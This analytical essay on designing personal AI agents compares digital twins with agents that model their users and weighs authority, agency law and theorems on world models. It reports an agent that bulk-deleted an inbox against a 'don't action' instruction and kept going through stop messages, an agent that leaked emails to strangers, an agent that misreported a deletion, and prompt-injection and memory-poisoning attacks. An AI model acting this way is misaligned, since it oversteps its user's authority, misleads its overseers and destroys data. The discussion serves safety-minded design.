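Two philosophers explained the underlying problem in 1979. John Perry, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn bag that he was making a mess, then realising that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that someone with a torn bag was making a mess, but he didn't stop and deal with his own bag until he believed "I am making a mess". David Lewis, in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, proposed that the object of such a belief or desire is a property that the person ascribes to herself. If she wants to be rested, she wants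 to have the property of being rested. Anyone else with exactly the same desire wants to be rested themselves, and need not care whether she is.

Let U(w, x) be how good a world w is from the standpoint of x. The user cares about U(w, user). Her twin, an exact copy of her, uses the same function but from its own standpoint, so it cares about U(w, twin). She needs an agent that cares about U(w, user) even though it is not her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot with the same fault as the twin. It adopts its owner's taste for coffee and gets a cup for itself.

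Software has no use for coffee, but it could more easily copy its user's other wishes, such as the wish to get credit for her work or to go on existing. Gwern plans to drop the version of the twin that predicts its user worst and train a replacement. A version that had copied her wish to survive would have some reason to object. One LessWrong commenter expects that his twin would spend its time courting the twins of attractive women. In andsoitis's Hacker News thread on *Guardian Angels*, someone else jokes that his twin will come to consider him an inefficient version of itself who uses up its tokens.

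How serious this is depends on what the model takes "I" to mean. In the user's own emails the word nearly always means her, so a twin that continues them may serve her interests without representing who it is. But a capable agent has to know that it is a program, since, for example, it can accept a dinner invitation but can't go to the dinner. A designer could train it to treat "I" as the user's name, which would probably help. That agent would still know that it isn't her and would work for what she wants, so it would be close to an agent with a user model.

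### Emulating her, only better

Gwern wants the twin's work to resemble the user's but be of higher quality. The commenter who raised the problem of copied preferences thinks this understates the difficulty, because knowing how to make an emulated person smarter and loyal to the original, without corrupting its values, would already be an almost complete solution to alignment.

The essay's partial answer is that the twin can do better by working harder. It can write more drafts, or carry out an exercise that Gwern could specify but lacked the patience to finish. His target is a hundredfold gain in productivity, from less than one good essay a month to one to three a day. He chose this target because it doesn't require anyone to oversee a superintelligence.

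Extra effort could plausibly produce modest gains, but something has to pick the best of the fifty drafts. If the twin picks the one it predicts she would like most, it acts like Christiano's approval-directed agent, and will tend to pick drafts for which it overestimates how much she would like them. The imitation bounds don't address this problem, because they limit only how far a copy falls short of the expert.

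A faithful copy also keeps the person's weaknesses. The great-aunt's arrangement depended on her daughter being a different person, and a twin of the great-aunt might have believed the same callers. Gwern wants to copy a user's values and leave out her gullibility, but her emails contain both, and training a model to predict all of them doesn't separate the traits she wants to keep from those she would rather lose. He does say that users should keep developing their ideals so that the twin has something worth emulating, but this leaves most of the improvement to the user.

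Another LessWrong commenter thinks imitation wastes the different strengths of people and models. In his view, people are better at handling new situations and setting a direction, while models are better at fast, familiar work and have more general knowledge. If the user doesn't speak Portuguese, a strictly faithful twin would have to act as though it didn't either. Gwern clearly doesn't want that, and his first principle is that the twin must amplify the user. But amplifying the user is a different objective from predicting her, and the training he describes mostly serves prediction.

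Amplification also helps the user, whoever that is. A Hacker News commenter asked whether a successful scammer could have a twin, and someone replied that he could and considered this central to the proposal.

### Whether a twin is harder to manipulate

A chatbot treats any text it reads, including a stranger's email, as a possible instruction. Attackers exploit this with *prompt injection*, which hides commands in ordinary text. The agent then becomes a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its authority. Gwern speculates that a twin would resist much better because it has a model of who it is. If an email tells it to send its passwords abroad, it has no more reason to comply than the user would have. Its memory should also help, because it could train on the correction after an attack, whereas the same attack can work repeatedly on a frozen chatbot.

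One LessWrong commenter agrees that the old tricks would fail but expects new ones to replace them. He regards any persona as a thin layer over a model that tends to continue whatever text it is given. If the twin writes notes to itself about its personality, an attacker can imitate them. An email might contain a passage in the user's own style saying that she has always paid her brother's debts without asking questions. The user would know that this was false, but the twin would have only its training to weigh against new and apparently relevant evidence.

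This could get worse if the twin learns from everything it reads. Gwern's log of training material includes documents the twin has read as well as the user's own words, so a successful lie might enter the weights and stay there. Nobody could open a file and delete it, as Piskala points out about knowledge stored in weights.

Other commenters suggest filtering the twin's inputs and outputs, or giving each user several partial twins with narrow powers, so that the one handling her legal affairs couldn't shop. These precautions seem sensible, but they would work just as well for an agent that was nothing like her.

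### Answering as her, or reasoning about her

Suppose a twin trained on ten years of the user's messages has to answer her brother's invitation. It writes "Drowning in work, sorry. Soon though!", which is almost exactly what she would have sent. An agent with a user model might write something stiffer, since a list of facts about her is unlikely to capture how she jokes with her brother. The twin therefore has an advantage when the reply has to sound like her.

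A twin and an agent with a user model also differ over when to ask the user a question. For example, a user may have turned down her brother's last nine invitations even though she wants to see more of her family. A twin asks when it is unsure what she would say, and it has almost no doubt that she would decline again. An agent with a user model asks when it is unsure what she wants, so it would ask her here because her refusals conflict with her wish to see her family.

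Good interview questions could narrow this difference. If the twin had asked her last month what would get her out on a work night, and she had said she goes if her brother asks twice, it would decline his first invitation and accept his second, and be right about her both times. It still wouldn't point out that she has refused him nine times since she said she wanted to see him more, unless that is the kind of thing she tells herself. To point it out, the twin would have to stop speaking as her and speak to her as a separate party. Gwern's twin already does this whenever it asks its user a question.

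## The case for starting from the agent's knowledge of its own authority and limits

A digital twin has to stop speaking as its user whenever it speaks to her. Any other agent is always a separate party from its user. People who want to start from the agent's self-model think it should know what kind of party it is: whose agent it is, what it may do, what it can do reliably, and when it doesn't know its user well enough to decide for her. They accept that a user model is useful, but they want the agent to know these things before it relies on one.

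### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had told the agent "don't action until I tell you to", and for weeks this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the agent's context window, the maximum amount of text a language model can read at once. The software then replaced the conversation so far with a summary, a step developers call compaction, and according to Yue, her instruction was lost.

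The agent started deleting email in bulk, with one command to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue sent several messages from her phone over three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", then ran to the computer to shut the agent down. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Afterwards the agent acknowledged that it had broken her instruction and saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting.

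Yue wasn't certain of the cause. She thought she might have missed a "be proactive" instruction when she removed them from the agent's files. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after her later messages. Still, the case separates knowledge of the user from knowledge of the agent's own authority. The agent had a list of emails to keep, which gave it a rough idea of what Yue wanted. It was missing the fact that it was only allowed to make suggestions. A better list would have made the deletions less harmful, but it wouldn't have given the agent permission to delete anything.

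Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the case into an experiment. An agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox after the user had told it not to act until she said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a neutral message such as "continue", and the agent deleted email in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction seems to account for most of the deletions, but an agent can also break a rule it has just read.

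Across several compaction methods and three kinds of long session, the summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions. Telling the summariser to look for them helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% in long chats. Storing the instructions separately and adding them back after each summary kept about 90% in those chats.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses with more capable models. In one programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one rule on average, and about two were missing after the tenth. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but a prohibition may exist only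 in the conversation. The same is probably true of much of what a user tells a personal agent.

### Permission needs its own record

AI Engineer's *Personal Agents*, a guide for developers, separates an agent's understanding of the person from its record of unfinished work and from its authority. An agent may remember that its user likes afternoon meetings, but it still has to check whether a particular meeting needs to happen. Knowing both doesn't authorize it to send an invitation. In the dinner example, the user's remark about her family helps the agent understand her, and her brother's unanswered message is unfinished work. The agent could have perfect records of both and still lack permission to reply.

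These records should also change for different reasons. New evidence can change the agent's view of what she likes, but under the guide, repeated success and past approvals never expand its authority by themselves. If she approves twenty refusals to salespeople, the agent has learned a lot about her taste, but it still needs her permission to send the twenty-first on its own.

The guide also distinguishes between questions that products often put behind a single "approve" button. When the agent asks which calendar to use, it is clarifying what she means. When she agrees that it may watch for family invitations, she consents to a continuing activity. When she approves a finished reply to her brother, she confirms only that message, and the agent may not send the same text to the whole family. People can easily lose track of what they have agreed to. In a 2022 study by Malkin, Wagner and Egelman,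 described in the guide, 23 pairs of people used a simulated voice assistant, and some assumed that continuing permissions would expire on their own.

Ordinary memory software tends to blur these distinctions. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, describe what they call authority collapse, in which an agent stores a claim but loses track of who made it. For example, a calendar can show that Friday is free, but it can't show that the user intends to book something. If the brother writes that she "always loves coming to us", the agent might store this as her own preference and later accept an invitation on the strength of it. In their notation, a stored memory m goes wrong when

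the uses that m appears to permit ⊄ the uses that its source permits

where ⊄ means "are not all among". The claim may well be true. The error is about what the agent may do with it.

To test for this, they wrote 350 pairs of interaction histories in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that couldn't authorise the action. They ran the pairs through seven ways of writing memories, each with seven language models, and found authority collapse in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining one avoided it by storing none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the systems stored 26% of the unauthorised claims and gave 17.8% of them too much authority, so about two-thirds of the unauthorised claims they stored had too much authority.

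When an agent then had to act on such memories without source labels, it took the unauthorised action about half the time. In a test of the whole process, automatic labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. Success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%, which is too low for the agent to be much use to its user yet.

### Authority in the law of agency

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the main American summary of the law on people who act for others. Section 2.01, which appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines "actual authority" by what the agent believes when it acts. The agent must reasonably believe that the principal wishes it to act in this way, and the belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations" to the agent. OpenCasebook's *Actual Authority* (2024) explains these as things the principal says or does.

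Under Section 2.02, which OpenCasebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, this authority covers whatever the principal has asked for or implied, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal means by an expression, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the expression means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand by it. A courier driving a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense. Someone asked to buy rare books may sign a purchase agreement, but not one that waives the principal's right to a trial over childhood bullying by the seller. The second example adapts a case in which a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form.

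An agent can't apply these rules without some view of what the person is trying to achieve and what she means by her words. But the rules also limit what it can do based on a prediction. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that its user wants to have dinner with her brother, but she has never said or done anything to suggest that it may answer her relatives. It has good reason to believe that she wants to go, but even a more accurate prediction of that wouldn't give it reason to believe that she wants *it* to accept for her.

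Predictions about the user matter more when they are reasons not to act. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If a user had told her agent to accept all her brother's invitations, and it then read about their quarrel, its authority might end even though she hadn't withdrawn it. A good user model can therefore help an agent recognize that it has lost permission, but the model alone can't give it permission. This seems a sensible rule for personal agents, because a mistaken prediction then usually leads only to an unnecessary question.

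These rules cover acts with legal consequences, such as purchases, and a family dinner normally has none. They also don't fully protect the user from an agent that exceeds its authority. Under apparent authority, a shop may be able to hold her to a purchase she never permitted if her conduct gave the shop good reason to think the agent could buy for her. A private list of permissions won't help her much then.

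### Whose agent is it?

Legal scholars including Kolt (2025) and Riedl and Desai (2025) have looked to agency law for governing AI systems. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt that it fits. The law assumes that one agent owes loyalty to one principal, or at least that everyone knows who the principals are. But the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the product and the user all shape what an AI agent does, and the user can't see most of this. In one test the paper cites, most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

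Undivided loyalty to the user wouldn't be a good solution either, in their view, because an agent that ignored its provider's safety rules whenever its user wanted would be a dangerous "henchman".

Agents are also poor at telling who is giving them orders. Cheong and colleagues describe tests in which an agent disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other sensitive data after someone who wasn't its owner said the request was urgent. In another case, someone gained administrator access just by using a false display name. One agent recognised that it should consult its owner about a stranger's request but complied without doing so, which is a problem for any proposal that relies on self-knowledge alone.

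Human agents have reputations, incomes and freedom to lose, so the law can set a standard and punish those who fall short. Cheong and colleagues point out that liability does not deter an AI agent in this way, so someone has to turn the duties into design requirements in advance. People who favour an explicit self-model can accept this, because they already want to write down the agent's role and limits. But the company often writes that description, and if it leaves out its own commercial arrangements, the agent may sincerely but wrongly report that it works only for the user.

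### What the user believes about the agent

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Goal Alignment* that many badly stated goals come from users' mistaken beliefs about what the agent can do and how it will go about a task. In their example, a user asks a household robot for tea and tells it to fetch a ladder, climb it, take down the good tea leaves and brew them. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot will fail if it tries to follow her plan exactly, but if it ignores the plan, it will use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

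They propose that the robot work out what her plan would achieve if her beliefs about the robot were true. It proceeds as follows:

1. It simulates her plan in its model of her beliefs, which gives an imagined final state. Everything she wants is somewhere in that state, along with side effects she doesn't care about.
2. If it can achieve the whole state in some other way, it does so and asks nothing.
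3. Otherwise, it scores the facts in that state by how likely she is to want each one and how much an answer would help it plan.
4. It asks about these facts one at a time, until it has a plan that is sure to satisfy her or knows that none exists.

The probability that she wants a particular fact f is proportional to

e^(−β × |C − C_f|)

where C is the number of steps in her plan and C_f is the number in the shortest plan that, as she sees the robot, would produce both the tea and f. The parameter β measures how consistently she chooses short plans. Suppose her plan takes five steps, and she thinks the robot could make tea with the poor leaves in two. A fact that comes free with the two-step plan, such as the tea being in a cup, doesn't explain why she took three extra steps. With β = 1 it gets a weight of e⁻³, or about 0.05. If good leaves require all five steps, they get a weight of 1.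 Her detour is therefore evidence that she wants good tea. It is equally good evidence that she wants the robot to use a ladder, so the robot has to ask about that.

Asking "is that all you want?" wouldn't work, because she would never think to mention that tea needs water. The robot does better to ask about one specific fact at a time. It needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems. In one of the largest, it asked about 29 questions on average, compared with 55 for a robot that asked about every possibility. It saved few questions in most of the block-stacking problems, which had fewer facts to ask about. The people in these tests were simulated, and the robot knew exactly what they believed about the robot, which is a lot to assume. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) extends the approach from goals to reward functions.

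A personal agent's user can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose she tells her agent to accept her brother's invitations whenever she is free, and assumes it can see the paper calendar in her kitchen. An agent that knows it can't see that calendar, and suspects she thinks it can, would check with her before accepting. Yue likewise expected her agent to treat the real inbox as it had treated the test one. If the agent had considered its own memory limits, it could have warned her that a long job might push her instruction out of its context. Both responses depend on an accurate self-model, but also on a model of what the user believes.

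### Whether agents know what they can do

An agent that is meant to ask for help when it can't do a task has to recognize when it can't. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether language models could predict their own success at a task. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling likely successes from likely failures. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. The models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally given their estimates, so their bad decisions came from the estimates.

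Agents can greatly overestimate their chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents using Gemini gave themselves a 77% chance of having succeeded when the true rate was 22%. In the dinner example, a right answer is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −10, and asking is worth 3 once the interruption is counted. An agent that is 77% sure expects 5.4 from acting, so it doesn't ask. If its real chance is 22%, acting is worth −5.6. The paper also found that agents tended to judge themselves most accurately when prompted to look for bugs in their work, which would be easy to try in a personal agent.

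Training may help as well. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that uses the outcomes of an agent's attempts to train it to estimate its chance of success at each step. The method made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early sign of the result. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) studied small models working on programming and database tasks, and found that signals in the models' internal activity predicted success better than measures based on their text output. The models therefore seem to carry some information about their own reliability that doesn't show in their answers, and a separate monitor could use it to decide when to stop them.

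A computer can check the results of these tasks, but nobody can test whether an agent was right to refuse a brother's request. An agent could therefore be well calibrated about code and still have little idea how well it knows its user.

Asking an agent to explain itself is even less reliable. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant features of the prompt, such as the position of the correct answer in earlier examples, changed a model's answers, but the model gave plausible reasons that never mentioned them. They also describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted some names from its memory, when it had removed them from a file but not from its current conversation. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, mention more encouraging experiments by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in which models reported some of the preferences behind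 their decisions with measurable accuracy. Yoshizawa and Kanai add that this doesn't by itself establish introspection. For now, a user can find out what her agent has sent more reliably by checking the outbox than by asking the agent.

### Where an assistant's character comes from

Part of an agent's picture of itself comes from its training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text by and about people requires it. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

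This would explain some odd results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people, as though it had inferred that it was playing someone malicious. The same code did not have this effect when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. Researchers also trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Researchers have also found that models use the same internal features for traits such as sycophancy in human characters and in the Assistant, and that strengthening those features changes how the Assistant behaves.

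If this is right, a description of an agent's role can influence its behaviour as well as inform it, which is a reason to write one. But the characters a model has learned from are mostly human, and they can give it false beliefs about what it is. One Claude model managing some vending machine sales promised to deliver a customer's order in person and claimed to be wearing a navy blue blazer. A personal agent that models itself on a human secretary might similarly assume that it has a secretary's usual permissions. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, say they are unsure how complete their account is.

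A good character doesn't replace a record of authority either. Yoshizawa and Kanai note that many agents can share one persona and still build up different memories. Two equally conscientious agents might serve two sisters, only one of whom lets her agent answer the family, and the agents would differ only in their records. After the deletions, Yue's agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. The promise sounded conscientious, but any protection would depend on the rule the agent saved and on whether the software showed it that rule before the next deletion.

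### What to do within the mandate

Critics object that an agent can know exactly what it may do without knowing what it should do. If a user lets her agent answer family invitations, its permissions allow it to accept or decline her brother's invitation but don't help it choose. Talebirad and colleagues hold that a personal AI system needs a model of the user's goals, constraints and commitments to plan and act for her.

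Supporters can agree with this and still put authority first. In the simplest version of their view, the agent chooses

the action a in A that maximises E[value to her | a]

where A is the set of actions she has permitted. The user model ranks the actions in A but can't add to them. Suppose A contains drafting, asking and waiting, but not accepting. An agent that is 68% sure she wants to go would expect 3.6 from accepting and gets 3 from asking, so the limit costs her 0.6. At 95%, accepting would be worth 9 and the limit costs her 6. But if she and her brother have quarrelled and the real chance is 20%, accepting would be worth −6, and the limit saves her 9.

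The limit works even if the agent has never considered the possibility of a quarrel. An agent that relies on its own uncertainty to stay cautious lacks this protection, which is probably the best argument for starting with authority. The figures also show why the user should extend A as the agent proves reliable, since she loses more from a fixed limit as the agent's predictions improve.

A harder version of the objection is that the agent may need to understand her goals to know what A contains. If she tells it to "sort out Friday", that might include asking a client to move a deadline. Under section 2.02, whether it does depends on her objectives and on what she usually means by such phrases, so an agent with a poor user model can misjudge its own authority. The agent can ask her about unclear cases, but AI Engineer warns that people who get too many approval requests start approving them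 by reflex. Some limits need much less interpretation. "Don't delete anything until I tell you to" means nearly the same thing whatever she wants from her inbox, and software can enforce it by withholding the delete command until she approves.

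## Does acting well for someone already require a model of them?

Even an agent that strictly follows its permissions may need some idea of its user's goals to know what those permissions cover. Critics of action without a user model argue more generally that an agent that reliably does what its user wants must have a model of her somewhere, perhaps in its weights or its notes. On this view, designers can't really choose between modelling her and merely acting in line with her. Talebirad and colleagues argue similarly that a 1970 theorem linking good regulation to having a model of the thing regulated is a reason to model a user's goals, commitments and constraints.

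Several newer theorems connect competence with models more carefully, but they all concern environments, such as a maze or an airport, not what a person wants. Applying them to users therefore requires a separate argument.

### What an agent's actions can depend on

The critics' argument is strongest where it relies on the information limit described earlier, I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H). This follows from a chain of dependence:

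S → H → A

The user's state S affects the agent's history H. The agent chooses its action A from H and any general knowledge it has, such as how people usually answer their brothers, which is the same for every user. The action therefore can't contain more information about this particular user than H does, and it may contain less.

Suppose an agent serves one of two users and each is equally likely. Both have a brother's invitation and work on Friday, but the first wants to accept and the second wants to decline. Nothing in the agent's history shows which of them it is serving. If it accepts with probability q, its average chance of being right is

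½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

whatever q is.

If the agent follows a clue that points to the correct user 80% of the time, it is right 80% of the time, and its actions carry about 0.28 bits of information about which user it serves. Conversely, if an agent is right 90% of the time, its actions must carry at least 0.53 bits of this information.

So an agent needs information about its user to act competently, at least when users are evenly divided. It needs much less when most users agree. If 95% of users would want to accept, an agent that knows nothing about its own user can accept every time and be right 95% of the time.

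However, the history includes the user's answers to the agent's questions. An agent that asks her "yes or no?" and passes on the answer has the full bit it needs, and can delete it as soon as it has replied. The limit shows that the agent needs information about her, but not that it needs a lasting model of her.

### From regulators to general agents

Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that control requires a model. Their regulator responds to events in a system, as a control tower responds to the positions and fuel levels of aircraft. Each event and response together produce an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible.

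Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event. If it sometimes gave two responses to one event and these led to different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by favouring whichever outcome was already more common, so it wouldn't be optimal. If both responses led to the same outcome, it could drop one and be simpler. The result is a function from events to responses, which they call a model of the system. They accept that some optimal regulators aren't models, but consider those unnecessarily complex.

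This is a very weak sense of "model". An agent that declines every invitation makes its user's evenings predictable and always responds to the same event in the same way. By this definition it is a model of the system it regulates, even though it gives her brother and a salesperson the same answer. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the function from states to actions may assign the same action to every state, which they don't regard as meaningful evidence of a model. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that a real model must make predictions about the system that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. One proposed repair is to limit how much information the regulator can carry. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2023), johnswentworth argues that this can force the simplest optimal regulator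 to build a model internally.

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger theorem of their own, about agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
- some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other;
- the probabilities of moving between states never change;
- the agent doesn't act at random, and achieves every goal of up to n successive steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

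From the policy of such an agent, anyone can then work out roughly how the environment behaves. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with unknown probability P. The agent gets a choice between two goals, which are to try the action n times and reach that state at most k times, or to reach it more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. If P is 0.3 and n is 50, its choice switches when k is around 15, and 15 divided by 50 gives the probability. In the theorem, n counts the steps in the whole goal, and the error in the estimate is at most

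√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), this is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem has limits that matter for personal agents. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it pursues only goals whose success depends on its next action alone. Agents that are imperfect, or that plan only a limited number of steps ahead, may never have to learn about rare events, such as a quarrel between a user and her brother.

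In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start from a set of good situations, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 °C. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay in that set forever. They prove that an observer can interpret each internal state of every good regulator as a belief about the environment, and that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input.

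The observer chooses which goal to attribute to the agent, and another observer might choose a different one. The beliefs may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. A program that declines every invitation for after seven in the evening is similar. An observer could interpret it as believing that its user likes quiet evenings, but nothing she did would change that belief. In this sense every competent agent has a model of its user, but the sense is too broad to give designers a reason to prefer one kind of agent to another.

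### Different memories for different situations

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) give a more useful result for this question. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, they consider an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. It sees the current state and has a memory of what has happened so far. Suppose that two environments lead it to the same visible state, but the good actions there are completely different. If its memory were the same in both, it would act the same way in both and be wrong in at least one. An agent that does well in both must therefore have different memories when it reaches that state.

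Yamin and colleagues measure the difference with total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They prove that it is at least

1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ργᵗg)

for each environment. Here ε is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible value, ρ is the minimum probability that it reaches the shared state, γ is the discount factor, t is the step at which it gets there, and g is the gap in value between the good actions and all others.

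Suppose the agent always reaches the shared state at step 1 in both environments, so ρ = 1 and t = 1. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, the gap is 1 and the error is 0.1. Then each η is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the memory distributions differ by at least 0.78. If the two environments were equally likely, someone who could read the agent's memory could correctly guess which one it was in at least 89% of the time.

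The guarantee weakens if the decision comes later, because discounting makes a late mistake matter less. At step 10 the minimum difference is 0.43, and from step 16 onward there is no guaranteed minimum. For an agent that works for the same person for years, the theorem is informative only if the discount factor is very close to 1 or the step count restarts with each task.

Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small maze called ForkWorld. The agent goes down a corridor to a fork and has to turn up or down to reach its goal, but half the time the up and down controls are swapped. An agent without memory can't succeed more than half the time, and the one they trained succeeded 19% of the time because it often failed to commit to either direction. An agent that could see its last few moves succeeded 88% of the time, and two agents with longer-lasting memory succeeded 75% and 78% of the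 time.

The researchers then tried to tell from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, this was impossible because nothing in the corridor had revealed the answer. After the agents with memory had tried one direction and come back, the researchers could tell with 97% to 100% accuracy. This illustrates the information limit well, but it relies on the agent being able to come back, whereas an agent that tries out a refusal on a user's brother can't undo it.

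Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a similar result for agents that only have to do well on average. Suppose one user accepts 90% of her brother's invitations and another accepts 10%, and the agent has to predict what each will do. If it has a separate memory for each user, it can be right 90% of the time. If it has the same memory for both, it is right 50% of the time on average, 44% below what it could achieve. But Nayebi stresses that the result depends on the tasks. An agent doesn't have to remember a difference that affects none of them. If it only schedules meetings, it can do that very well without any information about a user's family.

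### From environments to people

These theorems are less decisive when the hidden fact is what a person wants. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the agent receives its goal as an input, so it doesn't have to learn what the user wants. A very capable agent that only follows instructions therefore fits the theorem. If the user is part of its environment, an agent that can carry out long plans involving her must still have learned how she tends to react. People also break some of the assumptions, since their habits change and they can't always return to an earlier state of a relationship.

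Yamin and colleagues' theorem covers environments where each outcome always has the same value and the hidden difference affects only what actions lead to. Two users who need opposite answers resemble two mazes with opposite controls, but users who want different things differ in what they value, so the theorem is harder to apply to them than the resemblance suggests.

One way around this is to treat the user's reaction as the outcome. Accepting dinner then leads to a pleased message from one user and an annoyed one from the other, and the agent's goal is always to get the pleased one. The theorem applies, but only to differences that show in how users react. If a user thanks her agent for every refusal and regrets them all in December, the agent can do perfectly by this standard with no trace of her regret in its memory. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under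 Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends Richens and colleagues' theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state of the world, as long as their goals are about its real state. If the goals are only about what the agent observes, even an optimal agent may not need to know the world behind its observations.

The argument is weaker still when the agent can ask the user a question. The theorem requires that no single action be good enough in both cases, but asking may be good enough for both users. In the dinner example, the right answer is worth 10. If having to answer a question lowers that by 2, asking is worth 8, and the gap between the right answer and the next best action is 2. Leaving discounting aside, the theorem applies only to agents that fall short by less than half that gap, or less than 1. An agent that always asks falls short by 2, so it doesn't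 have to distinguish between the users in advance, and it still gives each of them 8 out of a possible 10. If a question lowers the value by 7 instead, the same agent gives them only 3, and remembering who they are would help much more.

Even an agent that has to remember something about its user may not need to represent her goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a single goal contains n log m bits of information about its environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions in each. By analogy, an agent that knows which of two replies to give in ten kinds of situation has 10 bits of information about its user. It could store them as ten separate rules, such as "accept if it's her brother", without storing why she would want to accept.

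Rules like these don't cover new situations. If an agent kept acting well for its user in hundreds of unfamiliar situations without asking her, it would almost certainly have learned something more general about her. None of these theorems shows whether it would have learned her goals, learned to predict what she would approve of, or learned to predict what she would do herself.

The critics are therefore right that an agent can't serve very different people well without information about them, and that an agent "without a model" often has some of this information in an unreadable form. But they are wrong to conclude that there is no real choice to make, because an agent that asks the user, one that predicts her approval and one that reasons from her goals may all reply correctly on Friday and still behave differently when her habits and goals conflict.

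### What a readable model adds

If an agent will hold information about its user anyway, an explicit model lets her see that information. She can read "prefers not to see her family" in a file and object before the agent answers her brother. With an implicit model, someone has to work out from the agent's behavior what it has learned. Richens and colleagues' procedure suggests doing this by giving the agent many hypothetical choices and noting where its answer changes.

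It works less well for agents with patchy abilities. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent isn't reliably competent, a model that differs from the true one can explain its policy equally well, so observing the policy isn't enough to identify every detail of the model. Simple choices also reveal little about how sure the agent is. Nayebi shows that agents can make the same yes-or-no bets in two environments with different probabilities. With the payoffs used earlier for the dinner, an agent declines if it thinks there's a 5% chance that the user wants to go, and also if it thinks there's a 30% chance. To find out which it believes, she would have to keep changing the stakes until it stopped declining.

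An explicit model is also easier to correct. The user can change "family" to "her children" in one line, whereas an agent with an implicit model needs new examples or further training, and she can't be sure what else will change. She can delete something by removing its entry, as long as the agent hasn't copied it elsewhere. Talebirad and colleagues want summaries to record where each claim came from, which would make copies easier to find. They also want the agent's conclusions about her to have the same privacy protection as the data behind them, because a user who shares her sleep records may not expect the agent to infer an illness from them.

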